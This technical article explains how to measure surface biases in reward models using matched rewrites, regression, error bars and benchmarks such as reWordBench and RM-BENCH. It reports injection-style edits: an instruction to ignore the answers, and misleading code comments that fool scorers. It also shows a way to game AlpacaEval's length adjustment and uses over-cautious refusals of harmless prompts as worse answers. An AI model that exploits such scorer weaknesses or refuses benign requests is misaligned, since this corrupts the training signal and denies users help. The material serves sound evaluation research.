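The choice of method changed the conclusions about real reward models. For FsfairX, ArmoRM and a reward model from NCSOFT, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from comparing longer answers with shorter ones that differ in other ways. NCSOFT designed its model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimates, the model improved less on length than by the naive estimates, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

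These results depend on how GPT-4o lengthens an answer. It mostly rewords and elaborates, so a small effect here doesn't rule out a large one when answers are lengthened by repeating sentences or pasting in a paragraph. Two rewrites each for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to try on several kinds of lengthening.

### Edits made by rule

A program that inserts a fixed string leaves the original answer identical to the last character, so it can't correct a typo or drop a fact by accident. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, use such insertions for four of the seven biases they study, including a note that the answer has been carefully revised. They needed a language model to rewrite the prose for wordiness and tone, and they had people check those rewrites.

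*reWordBench* is probably the largest collection of edits for reward models. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the preference pairs in RewardBench and scored the results with ten reward models. Some transformations use fixed templates, some imitate natural noise such as typos, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety. The table lists a selection of the transformations, with pairwise accuracy for one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

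| Edit | Does the meaning survive? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | Yes, though the style suffers | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | Yes | 92% | 91% |
| Better answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Yes | 91% | 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | Yes, for a human reader | 90% | 59% |
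| A neighbouring key typed in 30% of words | Usually | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | Not guaranteed | 91% | 75% |
| "# bad" after every line of both Python answers | Yes, the code runs the same | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after the better code, "# good" after the worse | The code runs the same, but the comments mislead | 93% | 22% |
| Formats of the final answers swapped in mathematics | Yes | 95% | 73% |

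Even a template that leaves an answer's content unchanged can justify a lower score, since an answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks looks worse. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly apply the same edit to both answers and check whether the ranking stays the same. Adding the comment "# bad" to both code answers didn't change the Skywork model's accuracy, but when the comments favoured the worse code, accuracy fell by 35 to 86 points across the ten models. That drop is a large surface effect if the rubric covers only what the code does, but a rubric that rewards accurate comments would justify part of it.

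The paraphrase result is harder to interpret. The Skywork model dropped 16 points on paraphrased text, four times its drop with typos, although the paraphrased text was clean. The model may depend on particular wordings, or Llama-3-70B may have removed some of what made the better answers better when it paraphrased them. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks that the meaning was preserved. For some other natural edits, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old and new text. That threshold seems loose, since their example of converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

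Templates need proofreading too. The printed template for Rot-2, a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, describes a shift of 13. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 91% to 60% on prompts in this cipher, but the template error makes it hard to know how much of that drop is due to the model.

Accuracy alone understates the damage, because some edits changed the scores a lot without changing the ranking of responses. The classifier with the highest accuracy before an edit lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses a similar set of edits, including stray usernames, odd punctuation and stylistic variations typical of language models.

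### A checklist for rewrites

Careful instructions reduce the number of faults to catch. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first has a language model quote the short passages that carry the property, then gives them to the editor as the places to change. The editor must keep everything else as close to the original as possible, including its errors. Each rewrite should then pass these checks before any reward model scores it:

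1. **Apply the rubric again, blind.** A grader marks both versions without knowing which is the original, and the evaluator rejects the rewrite if the verdict on any criterion changes. This matters most for lengthened answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests length with versions that contain additional explanation but are meant to keep the same facts, and additional explanation can easily earn a point. The grader shouldn't be the model under test, since it might miss the change for the same reason.

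2. **Compare the facts in both directions.** The evaluator lists the claims in each version and looks for any that the editor dropped, added or weakened. *DynaCF* automates part of this by rejecting rewrites that share too few tokens with the original and, in structured domains such as mathematics, those that fail to preserve every number. That would catch a changed dose, but not "go easy on" in place of "avoid taking regularly".

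3. **Match the length, unless length is the target.** Wu and colleagues had trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, and a language model judged that it selected better answers than an ordinary one. To rule out length as the reason, they kept only pairs of answers within three tokens of each other. The new model's answers still won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings. But only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie. It is better to match length when writing the answers than to filter for it afterwards.

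4. **Have people read a random sample.** *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how language models judge research ideas, had people review 320 pairs of originals and rewrites to confirm that the scientific content had survived. If reviewers find no faults in 320 random pairs, the true fault rate is probably below 1%; after 50 clean pairs it could still be 6%. Reviewers should also confirm that the intended property did change.

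An evaluator who discards failed rewrites should report how many there were and on which prompts, because the remaining answers may be those that were easiest to edit, such as short factual ones.

### Can style alone pick the better answer?

As a final check on the whole slice, the evaluator trains a simple classifier to tell better answers from worse ones using only style features. If the classifier succeeds, a reward model could succeed the same way without following the rubric.

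In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Each question came with criteria for what that user wanted. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the better answer using the criteria and the worse one to avoid them. This procedure doesn't hold style fixed, so the two answers might differ in style as well as substance.

One classifier received only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the topic. The other received five measurements: token count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation density and sentence count. Both trained on 80% of the users and made predictions for the rest.

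| Style features | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably identify the better answer. This seems to understate how well style predicts it, because guessing would give 50% and many of the reward models they tested scored between 60% and 72%. On the arts questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.9%, below the function-word classifier. The comparison may even favour the reward models, because if the classifiers labelled answers one at a time, an accuracy of 65% would correspond to roughly 71% on pairs, assuming the scores for the two classes of answer are normally distributed with equal variance. Still, some of this signal may not be an artefact, because an answer that meets a user's criteria may need different sentences from one that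 avoids them.

As a further test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every answer. Average word overlap between the better and worse answers fell from 0.404 to 0.344, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. This suggests the models weren't relying on stock phrases. It is weaker evidence about length or structure, which a paraphrase can leave intact. The accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from the main results for the same models, by about six points in two cases, which is larger than any change after paraphrasing.

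Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and 156 of the pairs needed at least one answer regenerated after the first round. In the final ratings, the better answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 on the personal criteria and the worse ones 1.44 to 1.49, as intended. But the worse answers also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could therefore beat chance by detecting general quality, without taking account of what the user wanted.

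The ibuprofen answers would fail the function-word test, because "Ask a pharmacist" contains "a" and "Read the leaflet" contains "the". If an evaluator made the same swap on a thousand prompts, a classifier could tell the two versions apart by looking for "the". The evaluator can fix this by checking which features the classifier uses, then varying the wording of the edits until those features no longer help.

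## Computing and reading the results

Once the answers have passed their checks, each reward model scores all four answers to every prompt. The table shows invented scores for three models on the ibuprofen answers. Only BP and BE tell the reader to ask a pharmacist. BE and WE open with the general disclaimer.

| Invented scores | BP (better, plain) | BE (better, elaborate) | WP (worse, plain) | WE (worse, elaborate) |
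|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Model C | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

These scores give four margins per model:

| Margin | Same-surface, plain (BP − WP) | Same-surface, elaborate (BE − WE) | Aligned (BE − WP) | Opposed (BP − WE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.5 |

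All three models get both same-surface pairs right, so a test that only compared responses with the same form couldn't distinguish them. Model B fails the opposed pair because it adds more to the score for the disclaimer than for the reference to the pharmacist. Model C fails the aligned pair because it subtracts as much for the disclaimer as Model B adds. Researchers have found both kinds of failure in real reward models.

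The evaluator computes pairwise accuracy separately for each type of pair $t$, over the $N$ prompts in the slice:

$$\text{acc}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[m_{i,t} > 0\big]$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the margin on prompt $i$. This formula counts a tie as an error. Rubric graders that return whole numbers produce many ties, so it helps to report those separately.

### Rubric effect, surface effect and interaction

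To measure how far the scores moved, the evaluator computes three quantities from the four scores on each prompt:

$$Q_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(BP_i - WP_i) + (BE_i - WE_i)\big]$$

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(BE_i - BP_i) + (WE_i - WP_i)\big]$$

$$I_i = (BE_i - WE_i) - (BP_i - WP_i)$$

The rubric effect is the average of $Q_i$ over all prompts, the surface effect is the average of $S_i$, and the interaction is the average of $I_i$. On the ibuprofen prompt, the rubric effects are 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3 for Models A, B and C. The surface effects are 0.3, 1.2 and −1.2, and the interaction is zero for all three.

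The aligned margin is the sum of the two effects, $Q_i + S_i$, and the opposed margin is their difference, $Q_i - S_i$. A model therefore gets both pairs right only if its rubric effect on prompt $i$ is larger than the absolute value of its surface effect, $|S_i|$.

The ratio of the disclaimer effect to the rubric effect is easier to interpret than either number alone. The better answer earns 5 points under the rubric and the worse one 3, so Model A adds 0.75 to the score per rubric point. It adds 0.3 for the disclaimer, which is equivalent to 0.4 of a rubric point. Model B adds only 0.15 per rubric point, so its disclaimer effect is equivalent to 8 points, more than the rubric's maximum of 5. The ratio becomes unstable when the rubric effect is close to zero, and then it is better to report the two effects separately.

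Averages can hide an interaction. Suppose Model D, also invented, scores the four answers 2.0, 1.4, 0.5 and 1.4. Its rubric effect is 0.75, its surface effect is only 0.15, and it ranks both the aligned and the opposed pair correctly. But its margin is 1.5 between the plain answers and zero between the elaborate ones. The disclaimer lowers the better answer's score by 0.6 and raises the worse one's by 0.9. These changes nearly cancel in the average, but they show up in the interaction, which is −1.5.

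### DynaCF's margin change and flip indicator

*DynaCF*, the training method that rewrites chosen answers in a neutral form, needs only three scores per pair. If $m$ is the margin between the original chosen answer and the rejected one, and $m^{\text{cf}}$ the margin after the rewrite, *DynaCF* computes

$$\Delta = \big|\,m - m^{\text{cf}}\,\big|, \qquad F = \mathbb{1}\big[m^{\text{cf}} < 0\big]$$

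It averages each over the available rewrites and adds them, with a weight on $F$, to get one sensitivity score per training pair. Taking BE as the chosen answer, BP as its neutral rewrite and WE as the rejected answer gives these values:

| | $m$ | $m^{\text{cf}}$ | $\Delta$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

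Models B and C have the same absolute margin change, although one rewards the disclaimer and the other penalises it. The flip indicator $F$ differs between them here, but it depends on which rejected answer is used. With WP in place of WE, Model B's new margin is +0.3 and $F$ is 0. $F$ also equals 1 for a pair that the model ranked wrongly from the start, because it depends only on the new margin.

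An evaluator who wants to know the direction of a bias should keep the sign of the change. The absolute value is still useful because opposite effects can cancel out when averaged across prompts. For example, if a disclaimer adds 1 point on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, its average surface effect is zero but its average margin change is 1.

*DynaCF* does not edit rejected answers, so on Model D it would measure the 0.6 that the disclaimer takes off the better answer's score but not the 0.9 that it adds to the worse answer's score.

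Its experiments also show how quickly such measurements go out of date. Setting the training weights from sensitivities measured before training lowered a small reward model's overall RM-Bench accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating the weights throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A slice result applies only to the model version it was measured on, so each new version needs a new run.

### The same effects from a regression

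A regression gives the same three effects and copes better with gaps in the data. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$,

$$R_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_Q\,q_{ij} + \beta_S\,s_{ij} + \beta_I\,q_{ij}s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is +½ for a better answer and −½ for a worse one, $s_{ij}$ is +½ for an elaborate answer and −½ for a plain one, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The term $\alpha_i$ gives each prompt its own baseline, because scores are comparable only within a prompt.

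With factors coded −½ and +½, $\beta_Q$, $\beta_S$ and $\beta_I$ exactly equal the averages of $Q_i$, $S_i$ and $I_i$ if every prompt has all four answers. With the more common 0 and 1 coding, $\beta_Q$ is the margin between plain answers only. For Model D that margin is 1.5, so reading it as the overall rubric effect, which is 0.75, would overstate that effect by a factor of two.

The regression is worth the effort when some rewrites failed their checks, because it can still use a prompt with three usable answers. It can also include more terms, such as one for length when the slice includes the third ibuprofen form.

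### Comparing models that use different scales

Multiplying all of Model A's scores by ten would raise its rubric effect from 1.5 to 15, but best-of-n would still choose the same answers. The score scales of real models differ this much, as those of ArmoRM and FsfairX did in the RATE examples. Reber and colleagues convert effects to Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, to compare them across models.

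The standard deviation should come from within prompts. One computed over all answers to all prompts would also include the meaningless differences between prompt baselines. An evaluator can draw $K$ ordinary answers to each prompt from the policy, score them, and pool their spread:

$$\text{SD}_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R(x_i,y_{ik}) - \bar{R}_i\big)^2}$$

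where $\bar R_i$ is the average score on prompt $i$. Dividing an effect by this number expresses it relative to the differences the model usually sees between answers. Using the four test answers for the spread would defeat the purpose, because a model whose scores hardly moved within the slice but varied widely elsewhere would look as responsive as Model A.

Within-prompt scaling also resembles how training treats scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use in *WorldPM*, takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a large raw effect from a model with large raw scores has no special influence on training.

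### How many prompts a slice needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the size of slice needed for an interval of plus or minus $h$:

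$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

At 70% accuracy, an interval of ±5 points requires 323 prompts and an interval of ±2 points requires 2,017. A slice of 100 prompts gives about ±9 points. Telling two models apart takes more prompts than measuring one. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 65% requires about 1,370 independent prompts per model, by the normal approximation used for power analysis in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations.

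Scoring both models on the same prompts reduces that number, because prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt and computes the standard error of the differences. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

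The prompts must be the units that the evaluator counts. Writing four versions of the disclaimer for 80 prompts produces 320 opposed pairs, but pairs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ the correlation within a group. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 it equals 2.5. The 320 pairs are then as informative as 128 independent ones, and the interval at 70% accuracy is ±8 points instead of ±5.

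Miller found corrections of this size in practice. The closest parallel to a slice of rewrites is MGSM, a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in several languages. Its standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each question. On a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

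Resampling by prompt, known as the bootstrap, accounts for the grouping. The evaluator draws $N$ prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's four answers together, recomputes every result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a result's recomputed values is its interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where a formula is enough, but it is convenient for scaled effects and for ratios such as the worth of a disclaimer in rubric points. If the prompts fall into related families, such as 30 questions built from one template about drug interactions, the evaluator should resample whole families.

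Grouped standard errors are less reliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. This affects general claims about reward models, because each model counts as one group. Someone who tests 15 models and concludes that reward models penalise disclaimers has only 15 groups, however many prompts each model scored.

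Rubric graders add another source of noise, since a grader that reasons before its verdict may judge the same answer differently on a second run. Averaging several verdicts per answer reduces this noise but not the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where results are yes-or-no and difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to get steadier results. In one of his examples, doing so triples the variance between questions.

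### Testing many slices at once

Five surface properties in four subject areas make 20 slices. If a model had no surface effect in any slice and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. *evalci* applies two standard corrections across all the comparisons a user runs, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

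Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It is less strict and probably suits a first search for biases. Holm's method is safer before announcing that a particular model has a particular bias.

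### Why a non-significant surface effect doesn't prove invariance

Suppose Model A's average surface effect is 0.3 in a slice of 20 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts. The 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.74. It includes zero, so the effect isn't statistically significant, but its upper end is about as large as the increase in Model A's score for a full rubric point. The slice is too small to show whether the disclaimer affects the model's scores, and reporting "no significant surface effect" would present a small sample as evidence that it doesn't.

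An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before scoring anything, the evaluator fixes the largest surface effect that would be harmless, called the equivalence margin. They conclude that the model is invariant for practical purposes only if the whole 90% interval lies between minus that margin and plus that margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%.)

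A margin of half a rubric point would be reasonable for the ibuprofen rubric. If every rubric point adds the same reward, a disclaimer with an effect smaller than that can't outweigh even the one-point criterion about paracetamol. For Model A, half a point is 0.375. With 20 prompts, the 90% interval is −0.07 to 0.67, which fails because it extends past the margin. With 600 prompts and the same average effect, the interval is 0.23 to 0.37, which passes. The larger slice shows that the disclaimer has an effect and that the effect is small enough to accept.

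The score a model gives per rubric point is itself an estimate, so the evaluator can allow for its uncertainty by computing $S_i - Q_i/4$ and $S_i + Q_i/4$ on each prompt. $Q_i$ is the effect of two rubric points, so $Q_i/4$ is the effect of half a point. The 90% interval for the average of $S_i - Q_i/4$ should lie entirely below zero, and the interval for the average of $S_i + Q_i/4$ should lie entirely above zero.

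An evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. The evaluator should also report how many individual prompts exceed the margin, since large effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average. A claim that a model passes all 20 equivalence tests needs no correction for multiple testing, because testing another slice can only make the claim harder to satisfy.

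### Adjusting for surface form without matched answers

When an evaluation has only the answers that models happened to write, regression can try to remove the influence of length or markup afterwards. The best-known version comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted

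$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{SD}(\Delta\text{length})}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's overall advantage, $\phi$ for the influence of length and $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so the fiftieth extra sentence counts for less than the first. Setting the length term to zero then gives the adjusted win rate.

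The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Preview, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterward, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is uncertain because it was measured on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

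LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena's human votes. Its regression has one term per model and four for style: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each style feature is the difference between the two responses' values divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for far more between responses of 40 and 20 tokens than between responses of 520 and 500.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
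|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markup only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for lists falls by nearly three quarters when length is added to the regression, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A study that measured only markup would therefore overstate its influence. With all four terms in the regression, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Arena has since extended the method to sentiment, but warns that positive answers may also be better.

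Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts, also has a style-controlled score. Wang and colleagues used it and AlpacaEval to judge answers that their reward models had picked from 64 candidates. On AlpacaEval, controlling for length sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether starting from WorldPM helped. For reward models trained on their largest preference dataset, starting from WorldPM lowered the 7B model's raw win rate by 2.3 points but raised its length-controlled win rate by 0.1. It raised the 72B model's raw win rate by 0.8 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate by 1.4. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so differences this small may be noise.

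Wang and colleagues also used regression to evaluate the reward models directly. They predicted the preferred answer from the difference in reward scores and the four Chatbot Arena style features. Adding the style features made little difference for preferences from trained experts but a large difference for votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4.

The method estimates how well a score tracks the part of people's preferences that style doesn't explain. It can't show whether the score follows style, because the style terms can cancel the reward model's own bias as easily as the voters' bias. Model B would appear unbiased, with a large correction for disclaimers. To find the bias, the evaluator has to regress the reward score on rubric quality and style.

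Regression also needs the right comparisons in the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control needs both short and long answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its equal-length win rate is an extrapolation.

Dubois and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate rose to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large length coefficients lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A four-cell slice doesn't have this problem, since every prompt includes both forms at both levels of quality.

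### Does adjusting for length remove content?

Longer answers often contain more information, so adjusting for length could remove credit for content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that GPT-4 as a judge mostly rewards information rather than length itself. Repeating each GPT-4 answer three times lowered the win rate below the original's 50%. The win rate rose when they asked for detailed answers and fell when they asked for concise ones.

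The pasting result is good evidence that this judge doesn't reward every kind of length. The other two results are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. This measure also rises with word count, so it may not distinguish a useful fact from a new but pointless sentence.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared ways of shortening a policy's answers by about 30% during reinforcement learning. Two methods that mixed length into the reward kept 68% to 76% of the quality gained from training on the quality reward alone. Their own method, which gives a bonus only to shorter answers that already score above their group's average, kept 98% to 102%. So much of the length was unnecessary, but penalising it less selectively also lost some of the quality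 gain. These figures don't translate directly into a correction for reward scores, because much of the quality measure comes from GPT-4.1's judgments on Arena-Hard-v2 and the token counts include the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

An invented example shows when the objection is right. Suppose a reward model follows the rubric perfectly, adding 0.5 per rubric point and nothing for length:

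| Answer | Rubric points | Words | Score | Score minus 0.025 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Full | 5 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Padded | 3 | 100 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

With only the short and full answers, a regression of reward on length gives a slope of 0.025 per word, and subtracting that length effect erases the full answer's lead. Adding rubric points to the regression doesn't help, because points and words rise together in these two answers, so their effects can't be separated. The padded answer makes them separable because it adds words without adding points. With all three answers, the regression gives 0.5 per point and zero per word, so no length correction is needed.

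The objection therefore holds when ordinary answers are adjusted for length alone, but it is much weaker when the regression includes rubric quality and the data include padded answers. Hu and colleagues instead propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. With this method, the gains from preference training for the TÜLU 2 models shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that length had inflated a real improvement. Matching also avoids assuming how scores change with length, although it doesn't show how much extra length would have changed the score.

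### From result pattern to conclusion

The evaluator first checks that the rubric effect is clearly positive in each form separately, which rules out both an unresponsive model and one like Model D. The evaluator then checks that the surface effect passes its equivalence test. A surface effect outside the margin is a bias even if the model ranks every pair correctly, because it might outweigh a criterion worth fewer points than the one in the slice. If the interval for either effect includes its threshold, the slice needs more prompts before it supports any conclusion.

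| Rubric effect | Surface effect | Typical errors | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive in both forms | Within the equivalence margin | Few, of any type | Follows the rubric | Model A |
| Small next to the surface effect | Positive, outside the margin | Opposed pairs | Rewards the surface | Model B |
| Small next to the surface effect | Negative, outside the margin | Aligned pairs | Penalises the surface | Model C |
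| Close to zero in both forms | Within the margin | About half of every pair type | Detects neither | A model that scores at random |
| Positive in one form, close to zero in the other | Can average out near zero | Same-surface pairs in one form | Follows the rubric only in one format | Model D |

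## Length and formatting

RM-BENCH, the benchmark with the Schrödinger's cat example, extends the four-cell design to length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text). Liu and colleagues collected a better and a worse answer to each of 1,327 prompts and put each answer in three forms, which gives six answers per prompt.

### How RM-BENCH is built

What makes one answer better than the other depends on the domain:

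| Domain | Prompts | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer, after people check the facts | The same answer with a factual error inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | A GPT-4o answer that matches the known solution | A GPT-4o answer that doesn't |
| Code | 228 | GPT-4o code that passes the unit tests | GPT-4o code that fails them |
| Safety: harmless prompts that sound alarming | 157 | A helpful answer from GPT-4o | A refusal from GPT-4o under over-cautious instructions |
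| Safety: harmful prompts | 284 | A refusal from GPT-4o | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |

For the chat prompts, GPT-4o received 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence and then corrupted its own answers. One example adds a third cruciate ligament to the human knee, and another lists Ubuntu as a web browser.

Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-BENCH mostly avoids this because GPT-4o wrote both answers to most prompts. For the harmful prompts, about a fifth of the benchmark, the two answers come from different models.

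Liu and colleagues report starting from 447 mathematics prompts but keeping 529 mathematics samples. Either one figure is wrong or some prompts occur more than once. If prompts do repeat, an evaluator should group the repeats when computing error bars.

GPT-4o's answers are long and use Markdown by default. Liu and colleagues asked it to remove the Markdown for the second form, and to summarise the plain version for the third. Pairing every form of the better answer with every form of the worse one gives nine comparisons:

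| | Worse: short | Worse: long, plain | Worse: long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Better: long, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Better: long, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy averages the three kinds of aligned pair, Normal accuracy the three kinds of same-surface pair, and Hard accuracy the three kinds of opposed pair. Comparing the long plain form with the long Markdown form is the closest RM-BENCH comes to a formatting test, and comparing the short form with the long plain form is the closest it comes to a length test. Hard accuracy combines both comparisons with a third in which length and Markdown both change, so evaluators should report all nine cells.

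### Scores since 2024

The first results, from 2024, covered nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, with accuracies of 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard pairs, its accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward, a far larger model, did worse on Easy pairs (81.0%) and better on Hard ones (56.1%).

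Liu and colleagues point out that the Skywork model's 46.6% on the Hard pairs is worse than random guessing, but the model gets 89.0% on the Easy pairs, where guessing would also get 50%. Together, the two scores suggest that the model responds to correctness and form about equally strongly.

Rating verbosity separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, so the correctness score should be higher for better answers whatever their length. Liu and colleagues found that correctness scores clearly separated better answers from worse ones only in the safety domain, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't. In mathematics and code, the scores overlapped heavily.

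The 2024 scores are now a poor guide to what reward models can do. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reprints results for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.0% on Easy pairs, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, and a variant that uses the 40-million-pair set reaches 93.5% on Hard. The starting model still matters a great deal. The version built on Qwen3-8B scores 70.1% on Hard and also trails the Llama version by nine points on Normal, so style doesn't fully explain its weakness.

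### Why Hard accuracy alone proves little

A scorer that always picks the plainer answer, regardless of content, gets 100% on the Hard pairs and 0% on the Easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues also used as a scorer, shows a weaker form of this pattern. Of the 20 models in their main results, it has the highest Hard accuracy (69.4%) and the lowest Easy accuracy (57.5%).

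Part of the reason may be how chat models are scored. A model trained with direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, doesn't output a reward, so Liu and colleagues compute one as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under that model and its probability under a reference model. When there is no reference model, they use the answer's log-probability alone, which normally falls with each added token. If SOLAR's scores were computed from log-probability alone, its preference for plain answers would partly come from this tendency to score longer answers lower.

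Wang and colleagues provide a more controlled example. They first trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork preference pairs, then looked for a way to weight the pairs that would make the model less biased. To do this they sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each part of RM-BENCH:

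$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the Easy, Normal or Hard pairs, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A positive value means that giving pair $j$ more weight should raise the loss on split $i$. Wang and colleagues aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, solved for the weights that should do this, and retrained the model. They call this method patterning. When a pair's weight was negative, they swapped its chosen and rejected answers.

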